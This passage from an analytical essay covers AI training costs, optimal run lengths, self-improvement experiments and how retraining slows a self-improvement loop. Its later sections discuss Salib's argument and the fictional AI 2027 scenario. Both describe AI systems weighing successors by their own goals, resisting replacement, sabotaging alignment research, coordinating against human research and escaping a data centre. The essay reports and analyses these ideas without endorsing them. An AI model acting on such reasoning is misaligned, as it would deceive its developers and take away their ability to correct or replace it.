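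The developer then has to repeat the post-training. It can reuse the training problems, checkers and example answers, so this takes less effort than the first time, though not necessarily less compute. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model spends most of the time writing attempts at the problems. Developers can put off retraining from scratch by basing several products on similar pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.

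Safety tests also have to be repeated, because a new model may have abilities or faults that its predecessor lacked. These tests appear to use a small share of the compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for one week, which covers all safety work, not just tests of new models. The delay may matter more than the compute, because testers have to wait for a nearly finished model and people have to read the results.

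### Limits on shortening a run with more chips

According to the time formula, a million chips could complete the training run in 3.4 days, compared with 34 days for 100,000 chips. In practice, utilization falls as the number of chips rises, and the run may also need more operations.

The usual way to employ more chips is to raise the batch size, so that each training step processes more text. The chips work on different examples, then average their gradients and make one update. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but once the gradient is already accurate, further text hardly improves it. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off with two formulas:

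steps = S × (1 + K/B)
tokens = D₀ × (1 + B/K)

B is the batch size, S is the smallest possible number of steps, D₀ is the smallest possible number of tokens, and K is the critical batch size, which depends on the task and the stage of training.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Tokens, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of K | 11 | 1.1 |
| K | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × K | 1.25 | 5 |
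| 10 × K | 1.1 | 11 |

Adding chips shortens a run almost in proportion until the batch reaches the critical batch size, after which the returns fall quickly. A developer who goes from the critical size to four times that size needs four times as many chips to finish in 62.5% of the time, and uses two and a half times as much compute. The critical size usually grows as the model improves, so developers often start with small batches. DeepSeek raised V3's batch size fivefold early in the run, to about 63 million tokens per step.

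Communication is a separate limit. Chips that hold copies of the same weights have to exchange gradients at every step. In a mixture of experts, each token also has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Developers often divide a model's layers among groups of chips as well, so that a batch moves through them like goods on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first pieces arrive. With p groups and a batch cut into m pieces, the simplest arrangement leaves the chips idle for this share of the time:

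idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 groups and 64 pieces, the chips are idle 19% of the time. If the developer splits the same batch among four such assembly lines, each line gets only 16 pieces, and the chips are idle 48% of the time.

DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule has fewer idle gaps and sends most data while the chips are calculating. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that sending tokens to experts can still add almost no time as models get bigger, provided the ratio of computation to communication stays constant. Spreading an unchanged model over more chips lowers that ratio, because each chip has less to compute between transfers.

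Finally, some steps have to happen in sequence. Each update starts from the weights the last one produced, and within an update the data has to pass through the layers in order and the gradients in reverse. V3's run had roughly 240,000 updates of about 20 seconds each. If an update took at least two seconds (a hypothetical figure) however many chips were used, the run would still last at least five and a half days.

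Current runs are probably some way from these limits. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that moving data would start to seriously lower utilization in a three-month run at about 10^28 operations. A run of 10^26 operations is a hundredth of that size, which leaves some room to finish sooner.

Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up. A model writes one token at a time, so more chips let it make more attempts at once but don't make a single long attempt much faster. At 100 tokens a second, a 50,000-token attempt takes over eight minutes, and 2,000 consecutive rounds of attempts and updates take nearly 12 days. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns partly from attempts made with slightly outdated weights.

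Shortening one stage also helps less as the other stages come to take up most of the time. Suppose pretraining takes 34 days, and post-training and testing together take another 21. Cutting pretraining to a tenth of its length would shorten the whole process from 55 days to about 24, making it little more than twice as fast.

### How long a run should last

Even a developer who could train for years would usually be wise not to, because a later run with better methods would overtake the long one. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model at time T, has a fixed stock of chips, and can't change the method once training has begun. Efficiency grows at a continuous rate g. A run that starts at time S lasts T − S and has an effective compute proportional to

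e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later improves the method but leaves less time. At the best starting time the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to S is zero:

g × e^(gS) × (T − S) − e^(gS) = 0, which gives T − S = 1/g

The best length for a training run doesn't depend on the number of chips or on the deadline, as long as the deadline is more than 1/g away. If the deadline is closer, the developer should start at once.

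If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, g is ln 6, or 1.79 a year, and the best length for a training run is 0.56 years, or about 6.7 months. If efficiency doubled every month, as it might with much faster research, the best length would be about 44 days. At any growth rate, the available methods improve by a factor of e, about 2.7, during a run of the best length. In 2022, when its estimates of progress were lower, Epoch AI used similar reasoning to argue that training runs would probably stay under 14 or 15 months.

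A run that is somewhat shorter or longer than the best length loses little effective compute. A run that lasts x times the best length achieves x × e^(1−x) of the maximum, which is 82% at half the best length. With sixfold annual growth, a three-month run would achieve 78%.

Several things favour shorter runs than the rule suggests. It treats the chips as useless before the run starts, when in fact they could run experiments or serve customers. It also assumes that the developer cares about only one date. A developer who trains one model after another wants a good model all the time. If every run takes L and each model then stays in service for L while its replacement trains, its methods are on average 1.5L old during its service. The developer gains ln L from the longer run and loses 1.5gL from the older methods, and the difference is greatest at

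L = 2/(3g)

That is 4.5 months with sixfold annual growth and 29 days with monthly doubling.

If a training run can use only the chips that were available when it started, growth in a company's stock of chips has the same effect as growth in efficiency. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the compute available to each new run grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, and efficiency grew sixfold a year, the combined growth would be 24-fold a year and the single-deadline rule would give 3.8 months.

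The rule changes a great deal if the developer can update the method during the run. In the most favourable case, every improvement takes effect at once and in full, and the compute used before the improvement keeps its value. The total is then

∫ e^(gt) dt from S to T = (e^(gT) − e^(gS)) / g

A training run that adopts algorithmic advances as they appear accumulates the most effective compute by a given end date if it starts as early as possible. Over a long period, its total approaches 2.7 times that of the best run ending on the same date with a fixed method.

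Most real cases lie in between, since a developer can change the data or the optimizer partway through a run more easily than the architecture. If a run in progress can keep up with a share r of the growth rate, its efficiency grows at rg after it starts, and the best length becomes

L = −ln(1 − r) / (rg)

| Growth in efficiency | Fixed method, one deadline | Fixed method, a series of runs | One deadline, half the growth rate adopted during the run |
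|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 6.7 months | 4.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Doubling every month | 44 days | 29 days | 61 days |

These formulas assume that early training never interferes with later training. A fresh run overtook OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute, which suggests that this assumption may not always hold. It is therefore safer to treat the lengths for updated runs as upper estimates.

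### The falling price of a successor

Training a competitive new model now costs much less than developers' spending on computing might suggest. Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. By the arithmetic above, each would have cost at most around $160 million at DeepSeek's 2024 rate, and less on newer chips.

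*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes post-training, citing a later clarification by an Anthropic employee. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers "most" models. Anthropic's largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more. backslashN is concerned that proposals to control AI by monitoring large stocks of chips work less well if a dangerous model needs only a modest stock.

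Magic's results from September 2026 are more extreme. Its model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $0.5 million and took around half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times as large, which predicted held-out text better than any open base model. Based on Magic's fitted curves, reaching that level with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost over $100 million. The saving came from the recipe rather than cheaper compute, since Magic appears to have got fewer operations per dollar than DeepSeek did in 2024.

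Magic's prices cover single runs, and the company gives no total for the years of experiments that led to its recipe. It judged the models by how well they predict text, mostly in the subjects it cares about. It deliberately gave less weight to local news, sport and facts about well-known people, where its advantage might be smaller or absent. Other developers' recent gains are smaller. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient.

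One researcher working with AI agents at Mirendil, an American startup that wants to automate AI research, pretrained the company's first base model in three and a half months, starting from an empty code repository, for under $10 million in compute. According to 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, the agents did over 99% of the programming, experiments and debugging. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) says the researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust.

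The model, Mirendil-Base, specialises in code. Mirendil trained it only on public data, without a teacher model or synthetic text. On seven code repositories that it had not seen in training, it predicted the code better than the base models of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 and came second to Kimi K3. Training a code model is a narrower achievement than training a general one. As of October, Mirendil had not begun the post-training that would turn the model into a product.

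| | DeepSeek-V3 | Magic, September 2026 | Mirendil-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5.6 million | $0.5 million and about $4 million | Under $10 million |
| What the price covers | Full training, without earlier research | Two pretraining runs | Compute for a project of 3.5 months |
| Staff | A large team | A startup | One researcher with AI agents |
| Stage reached | Finished model | Base models | Base model for code |

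Mirendil's three and a half months included building and testing the training software. A developer that already has working software should need less time to prepare for its next model. If agents can do most of that preparation, the time needed to produce a successor will depend more on the length of the training run.

### Why frontier runs may stay expensive

Even if a given model becomes cheaper to train, developers won't necessarily spend less on their best ones. Companies that compete on quality have a strong reason to use a more efficient method to train a better model instead of a cheaper one. The companies behind both cheap runs fit this pattern. Magic says it will keep scaling up, and by October Mirendil was well into training a larger model and had started a still larger one. Mirendil raised another $1 billion in November.

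Some improvements also yield large gains only in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that cut its runs to a hundredth of their size after such a discovery would lose part of the gain. Methods that researchers select for their performance in large runs may be more likely than others to depend on scale in this way.

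Total spending has grown even as individual models have become cheap. According to You, Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, one training run of 10^26 operations would have taken about 4% of that research budget. A company with this budget can afford several such runs a year, and it spends more on searching for better methods and on the computing its customers use.

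Training also uses chips that could be serving customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, a month of training on 100,000 chips will cost a company the revenue those chips could have earned, which may be well above the price of renting them.

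## Whether the system that finds an improvement gains from it

Cheaper training makes it easier to act on a discovery, but whether the system that made it gains anything depends on how that system is defined. In discussions of self-improvement, the "self" can mean at least four things, and one discovery can improve some of them without changing the others.

| What might improve | What it consists of | Effect of the overnight optimizer |
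|---|---|---|
| The running copy | One process on a server, with its scaffold and the text it is working on | None |
| The weights | The file of numbers that every copy uses | Part of the benefit, after further training |
| The line of models | The models that a developer trains one after another | The full benefit, from the next pretraining run |
| The developer | The company, with its chips, staff and customers | Cheaper models or better ones |

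A developer usually runs many copies of a model at once. If the developer fine-tunes the weights, the copies already running keep using the old weights until someone loads the new file. Switching a copy in the middle of a task also requires the new weights to process the whole text again, because the copy's KV cache holds keys and values that the old weights computed. Written notes survive the change more easily, and a successor can read them too.

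OpenAI's Dota 2 systems show that a line of models can improve while its older members do not, since Rerun's success did not change the weights of OpenAI Five. A developer can also gain when no model improves, for example by wasting less of its computing capacity.

### A shorter training run for later models

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its evolution-like search in *AlphaEvolve*. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps a varied selection of the good ones. Later prompts include some of these programs so that Gemini can build on them.

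One of the programs was a rule for dividing up matrix multiplications. Chips multiply large matrices in blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the surrounding operations. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real use. AlphaEvolve optimised the rule on half of them, using running times measured on real chips, and the researchers tested it on the other half. Multiplications ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding the new rule took days of automated experiments, compared with several months of engineering for the usual approach.

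The two percentages imply that this operation took up about a twentieth of the training time. A 34-day run would finish about eight hours sooner, and halving its length would take 69 successive savings of the same percentage.

Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training process, which is true of Gemini as a line of models. The Gemini models that proposed the code had already been trained, so the faster rule didn't affect their weights. It also doesn't make later models learn more from each training step, because the multiplications give the same results as before. Google can use the time saved to train a model for longer or to finish training sooner.

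AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which benefits the developer however it uses that capacity. Another of its discoveries made an attention routine 32% faster in a transformer that was already in heavy use. Copies of the model that are already running benefit from a change like this as soon as engineers install it.

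There is some evidence that improvements to Gemini could feed back into AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve did worse on a matrix multiplication problem when it could use only a small language model, so a better Gemini would probably improve it. The researchers called the gains so far moderate and said the feedback from one version to the next takes "on the order of months". They also proposed distilling AlphaEvolve's performance into the next base models, which would pass on some of its problem-solving ability as well as the savings in training time.

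By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the project. The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while also improving the model's quality. Klarna's model had no part in the discovery, and its gain was much larger than Gemini's 1%, possibly because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training heavily.

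*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes safety research that used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between a basic design and the best possible performance. A developer can add a probe to an existing model without retraining it. The probe helps the developer monitor the model but doesn't make it more capable.

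### A better scaffold around fixed weights

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for a complicated AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats three steps:

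1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The agents all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves, and its weights never changed. The original agent had only a tool for running commands and a simple file editor. It solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix problems in real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents found these gains through typical changes to their scaffold, which let them view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, and make several attempts at a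 task and have a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones and found that it outperformed both. In the first, the original agent did all the editing, so the agents it produced never edited themselves. This system improved early on but soon levelled off. The second had no archive and always modified the latest working version of the agent, so one bad change could hold back every later version. The result with the fixed editor is the best evidence that the full system's agents had become better at improving agents, as well as at solving the test problems.

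The improvements are in the scaffold's code, so other models can use them too. The table gives SWE-bench scores in percent.

| Model using the scaffold | Original scaffold | Best scaffold found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found it | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model in the same line, gained more than the model that found the improvements. In the Polyglot experiment, Anthropic's model edited the scaffold, but OpenAI's o3-mini used it to solve the tasks and so got the benefit.

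Some of the improvement was specific to the benchmark. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one evolved on Polyglot itself. But an agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. The researchers also used the benchmark scores to choose the best agent, which tends to make its score overstate its ability.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the script that trains its underlying model, but they left this out because training such models takes a lot of compute. They expect the fixed model to limit what the system can achieve.

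*Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that an agent with a better coding score will also be better at improving itself, which needn't be true. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search by the performance of whole families of agents, each an ancestor and its descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its scaffold, especially its tools, while it is running, so the running copy can benefit from its own discovery before it finishes its work. Hyperagents, from 2026, can edit its own procedure for modifying itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in several fields.

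### Training data for the model's own weights

A model can also contribute to its own further training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a set of statements that follow from the passage. A training program fine-tunes the model on the passage and these statements, then tests it with questions without showing it the passage. The method, called SEAL, also uses reinforcement learning to improve the self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, and the program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each one, then trains the model to write more like the one that helped most.

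The researchers tested SEAL on a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. For the first column of results, a fresh copy of the model learned each passage separately. For the second, a single copy learned 200 passages together and then answered all 974 questions about them.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
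|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passages only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passages and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passages and statements from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passages and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL did slightly better than training on statements from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But about half of its 14.3-point gain on single passages came from adding statements the model wrote before it had learned to write better ones. With 200 passages, reinforcement learning accounted for only 2.8 points of the 11.1-point gain. The facts came from the passages, so the model had found a better way to learn from them without gaining a new source of knowledge.

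In another test, a model with 1 billion weights learned to choose the settings for its own fine-tuning, including the learning rate and ways of varying the examples. In each task, the model had to solve an abstract puzzle after seeing a few solved cases. Fine-tuning with the settings it chose led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% without fine-tuning. The best settings chosen by people reached 100%, but the researchers had selected puzzles that could be solved with good settings. The final test included only eight puzzles.

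Unlike AlphaEvolve's discovery, SEAL's gain goes into the weights of the model that produced it. However, such gains are hard to accumulate because the method has no protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues had one model learn a series of passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, though it didn't collapse completely. Each self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the program had to fine-tune and test a model.

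Other researchers have tried to make such updates last. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures the effects of each proposed edit and accepts it, rejects it or reduces its size. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) addresses how to store knowledge from a model's context in its weights over time.

### The argument that an AI would avoid building a successor

The experiments don't depend on an AI wanting to improve. Engineers asked AlphaEvolve to reduce a program's running time, and it did. Motives could matter if AI systems gain more control over their own development, but the case for any particular motive rests mostly on argument.

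The usual view is that greater ability makes almost any goal easier to achieve. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on AI risk, therefore concludes that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will. The legal scholar Peter Salib, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), argues that most of them would have good reason not to. He applies words such as "goal" and "fear" to systems that act as if they have goals and fears, whether or not they have minds.

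Salib's argument applies a familiar worry about humans and AI to an AI and its successor:

1. A highly capable system could have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, it would usually have reason to protect itself and acquire resources.
3. Making sure that a new system has the intended goals, known as alignment, is an unsolved problem.
4. An AI that builds a more capable successor therefore risks creating a rival that could destroy it.

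Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal into that shape. The AI then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but the older AI regards all the metal its successor uses as wasted.

An experiment supports the premise that training can produce an unintended goal. Researchers trained an AI agent in a virtual world to open chests with keys, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When they then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. It had apparently learned to value keys for themselves. The experiment doesn't show that an AI would notice this danger and decline to train a successor.

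An AI also couldn't simply copy its goals into a new network, because they would be spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib's worry is therefore most serious for a successor trained from random weights. A successor that starts from the old weights might keep more of the old goals, and subliminal learning suggests that some traits can pass between related models even through text that has nothing to do with those traits. Neither effect guarantees that the older system's goals would survive.

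How much risk an AI should accept would depend on what it could gain. As an illustration, suppose that carrying on without a successor is worth 1 by the AI's own standards, a successor with the same goals would be worth G, and one with different goals would be worth nothing. If p is the probability that the successor shares its goals, building one is better on average when

p × G > 1, or p > 1/G

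If the successor would achieve ten times as much, a chance of success in aligning it just over 10% is enough. An AI that is averse to risk, or that expects a bad successor to do active harm, would require a higher chance. Salib's conclusion therefore holds only if the chance of success is low compared with the possible benefit, even if alignment is difficult.

### Copies, updates and the developer's choice

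Salib thinks a great deal depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, improving AI, and aligning a successor. He considers this order the most likely because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would then recognise the risk and stop improving AI until it had solved alignment, so Salib predicts a plateau instead of rapid takeoff, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, the AI wouldn't need to wait, but people would probably find alignment easy too.

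He drew a more modest conclusion in an interview with Lawfare, saying that if AI recognised the risk first, self-improvement would be "somewhat" less dangerous than the standard account suggests.

One reply is that an AI can do more by running exact copies of itself, without creating anything with different goals. The copies have the same weights, so they start with whatever goals those weights contain. Whether they cooperate depends on what the goals refer to. If each copy wants more paper clips to exist, they have reason to cooperate, but if each wants to make the paper clips itself, they compete for metal. Salib expects the second kind of goal to be more common because training usually rewards a system for its own actions. He also points out that large groups can behave in ways none of their members intended.

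Salib's argument has a harder time ruling out running the same model faster. He accepts that better hardware would be a relatively low-risk way for an AI to improve itself, though he notes that building it might require a chip factory and that a much faster system might develop different priorities. Faster software doesn't require a factory, and an AI could adopt a quicker attention routine like AlphaEvolve's, or a better scaffold, with much less risk to its goals than from training a new network.

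Another reply is that an AI could improve its existing weights instead of building a replacement, and so remain itself. Salib, writing as petersalib on the Alignment Forum, answered that this runs the same risk, because further training can change a system's goals and the system would then want to keep the new ones. This broadens his argument but weakens the case for refusing to build a successor, since refusing won't preserve an AI's goals if its developer regularly retrains it.

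The most practical objection is that the AI may not get to decide. Developers can train the next model themselves, or use AI tools that have no view of their own future. Salib grants that people might push ahead, and that competition between companies and countries encourages them to. He suggests that a few capable AI systems might coordinate to prevent this, perhaps by letting one another inspect their code, and might even sabotage human research. To do so, they would need far more influence than his basic argument assumes.

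Competition could also favor less cautious AI systems. If some systems refused to build a successor and others agreed, developers would get their next models from the ones that agreed.

The developer's plans also change the earlier calculation. If the developer is going to replace the AI anyway, carrying on as before is worth less than 1. Call its value v. Building a successor is then better when

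p > v/G

If v is 0.2 and G is 10, a 2% chance of passing on its goals would be enough. An AI that expected to be replaced would therefore have less reason to avoid successors and more reason to influence the next one's goals.

### A scenario in which one model designs the next

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes such a case. According to a note added that November, 2027 was the year its writers considered most likely for human-level AI at the time of publication, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The story works out one possibility in detail, and its dates and numbers are not experimental results.

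In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain trains its model Agent-2 continuously from January 2027, updating the weights every day using data that the previous day's version generated. This resembles SEAL on a much larger scale, and it assumes that the company can keep a model from losing old abilities as it gains new ones. Each day's work improves the weights, and every new copy starts with those improvements.

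Even so, continual training doesn't remove the need for new models. Agent-3 uses new ways of thinking and learning that Agent-2's researchers helped find. By September the company has Agent-4, a more efficient design that took about three weeks to train on a large part of its computing cluster. Agent-4's job is then to design Agent-5, which will have a substantially different architecture.

OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's written rules, but Agent-4 plans to make it serve Agent-4 instead. Another model catches Agent-4 sabotaging alignment research. In one of the story's two endings, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then faces Salib's problem of controlling a more capable successor. Agent-4 can't specify its own goals exactly because it has a jumble of competing drives. It settles on a single goal for Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

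The benefit goes to Agent-4 as a collective, not to any running copy. Individual copies don't resist being shut down, since that happens constantly in their research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. A copy could therefore help build a successor that ends the copy's own work and still serve what it treats as its interests.

*AI 2027* agrees with Salib on much of the sequence. Its Agent-4 can improve AI, recognises the danger, and has to work on alignment before it can safely go on. They differ mainly on how long this takes. Salib expects a pause that could last a long time, because alignment would be about as hard for an AI as for people. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work on it at 60 times human speed, and by November Agent-4 understands its own thinking well enough to start simplifying it. *AI 2027* mentions the opposite possibility in a footnote,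 which gives the difficulty of aligning a successor as one reason an AI might try to escape from its data centre instead.

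## How retraining would affect the speed of a self-improvement loop

Whether a real self-improvement loop could run as fast as the one in *AI 2027* depends partly on how long its training runs last. Tom Davidson estimated the effect of retraining in a March 2025 note for Forethought, which he described as rough. He calculated how quickly a developer's software would improve with and without retraining, assuming that AI systems had just taken over all its research and that its stock of chips stayed the same. Retraining caused a delay of about 20% under one of his methods, but made the whole process take about three times as long under the other.

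### The loop without retraining

Software here means everything that makes AI better apart from more or faster chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software further. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If the extra research more than makes up for this, each doubling of software takes less time than the last.

Davidson measures the acceleration by asking how many times software has to double before the pace of progress doubles. Call this number N, so that a low N means fast acceleration. Let S be the level of software, starting at 1, and let t be the number of months a doubling would take at the starting pace. Then

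growth rate = (ln 2 / t) × S^(1/N)

When S has doubled N times, S^(1/N) equals 2, so the pace has doubled as required. To find how long software takes to go from 1 to infinity, integrate dS / (S × growth rate):

T = (t / ln 2) × ∫ S^(−1 − 1/N) dS = N × t / ln 2

The total is finite because the first N doublings take half of T, the next N take a quarter, and so on. Real software would reach some limit before T, so T is best read as the time by which the acceleration will have ended. With N = 3 and t = 1.2 months, the formula gives 5.2 months, and Davidson's spreadsheet gives 5.

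The value of N is very uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a Forethought paper from August of that year, derives it from two other quantities:

1/N = p × (1 − 1/r)

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and p is the number of times the pace doubles when the amount of research labour doubles. The paper puts p at about 0.3, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and experiments need chips as well as ideas. With r = 2.5, N is 5.6, which Forethought rounds to 5. Davidson thinks N could be as low as 2 or above 10. If r is below 1, progress slows over time, so there is no explosion for retraining to delay.

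### Using a doubling to shorten training

Davidson's simpler method treats AI progress as a cycle of improving the software and then retraining the AI. To double the overall pace, a developer has to halve the time for both. N doublings of software halve the research time, but a training run with the same compute still takes as long as before. The developer therefore uses one more doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute, which takes half as long on the same chips. The pace now doubles only once every N + 1 doublings, and the total time becomes

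T = (N + 1) × t / ln 2

Retraining makes the loop take 20% longer when N = 5 and twice as long when N = 1, which would be extremely fast acceleration. It therefore causes the largest proportional delay in the scenarios with the fastest acceleration. In this model, retraining can't stop the acceleration, because the pace still doubles after a finite number of doublings.

### A spreadsheet with a 100-day first run

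Davidson's spreadsheet starts when a developer has just finished a 100-day training run, using 10^29 operations, that produced an AI able to do all of the developer's research. Software progress is already about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. In the version without retraining, all the chips work on research, and each discovery immediately makes the AI more productive. In the version with retraining, half the chips do research and the other half keep training the same AI. The AI's productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute, including the original run.

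The delay is already visible after 60 days. By then the training algorithms are four times as efficient, but half the chips have supplied only 30% as much compute as the original run. The average efficiency over those 60 days is about 2.2, so the total, as a multiple of the original run, is

1 + 0.3 × 2.2 ≈ 1.7

If the AI could use the new algorithms immediately, it would be about four times as productive. Instead, it is less than twice as productive, because most of its training still comes from the original run.

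Davidson's table gives totals of 1.6 × 10^29 after 60 days, 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200 days. His text gives gains of more than threefold after 100 days and a hundredfold after 200, but the table implies 2.5-fold and 13-fold. The table is probably right, since the calculation above nearly reproduces its first entry. A reader who relied on the text would think the loop speeds up much earlier than it does.

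The next table compares the two methods, with all times in months. The fourth column applies the N + 1 rule to the same starting values.

| N | Starting doubling time, t | No retraining (spreadsheet) | Retraining (N + 1 rule) | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 10.7 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 6.9 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 4.8 | 10 | Not reported |
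| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Part of the delay in the spreadsheet comes from dividing the chips. With half the compute, research initially takes twice as long to make the same progress. The total time T is proportional to this initial time t, so dividing the chips would by itself turn 5 months into about 10. The rest of the delay is roughly the time new training takes to outweigh the old. If the first training run lasts 30 days, there is less old training to outweigh, so the total stays close to 10 months.

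Developers also seem to spend less on training at present than an even split would require. In the estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 10% to 23% of spending on research compute. A developer that spent that share on training would lose less research, but would take longer to build each discovery into its AI.

### Sudden or gradual automation

The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about the period before full automation. Under the N + 1 rule, developers shorten their runs in step with progress, so by the time software improves ten times as fast as in early 2025, a three-month run has shrunk to about nine days. The spreadsheet starts at the same tenfold pace, but with a run that has just taken 100 days. This might happen if AI took over research suddenly and nobody had prepared.

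The more gradual the automation, the less retraining should slow the loop, because developers would have a good reason to shorten their training runs along the way. If efficiency doubles every month, the run-length rule gives runs of about one to one and a half months, so the 30-day results are probably a better guide than the 100-day ones. In the 30-day results, the loop takes about twice as long with retraining.

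Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months if the first fully automated researcher takes three months to train. He considers that pace much more plausible if training runs have already shortened to a month or less. Large gains from faster inference or better post-training could also make it possible.

### Training each model from scratch

In Davidson's spreadsheet, the AI keeps the full value of its old training and applies every new method at once, without ever restarting from random weights. This corresponds to q = 1 in the break-even rule. Experiments with the Muon optimizer suggest that a model that has already had a long training run may gain much less from new methods. Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet in which each new model must be trained from scratch. Davidson's note mentions this version but gives no results from it.

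A rough estimate is possible from the earlier calculations of run length. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the best run with a fixed method ends up with 1/e of the effective compute of a run that absorbs every advance, which puts it about 1.4 doublings behind. In a continuous series of fixed-method runs, the model in service is about two doublings behind on average. If research labour rises in proportion to effective compute and p is 0.3, the pace of research falls to between

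2^(−0.3 × 2) ≈ 0.66 and 2^(−0.3 × 1.4) ≈ 0.75

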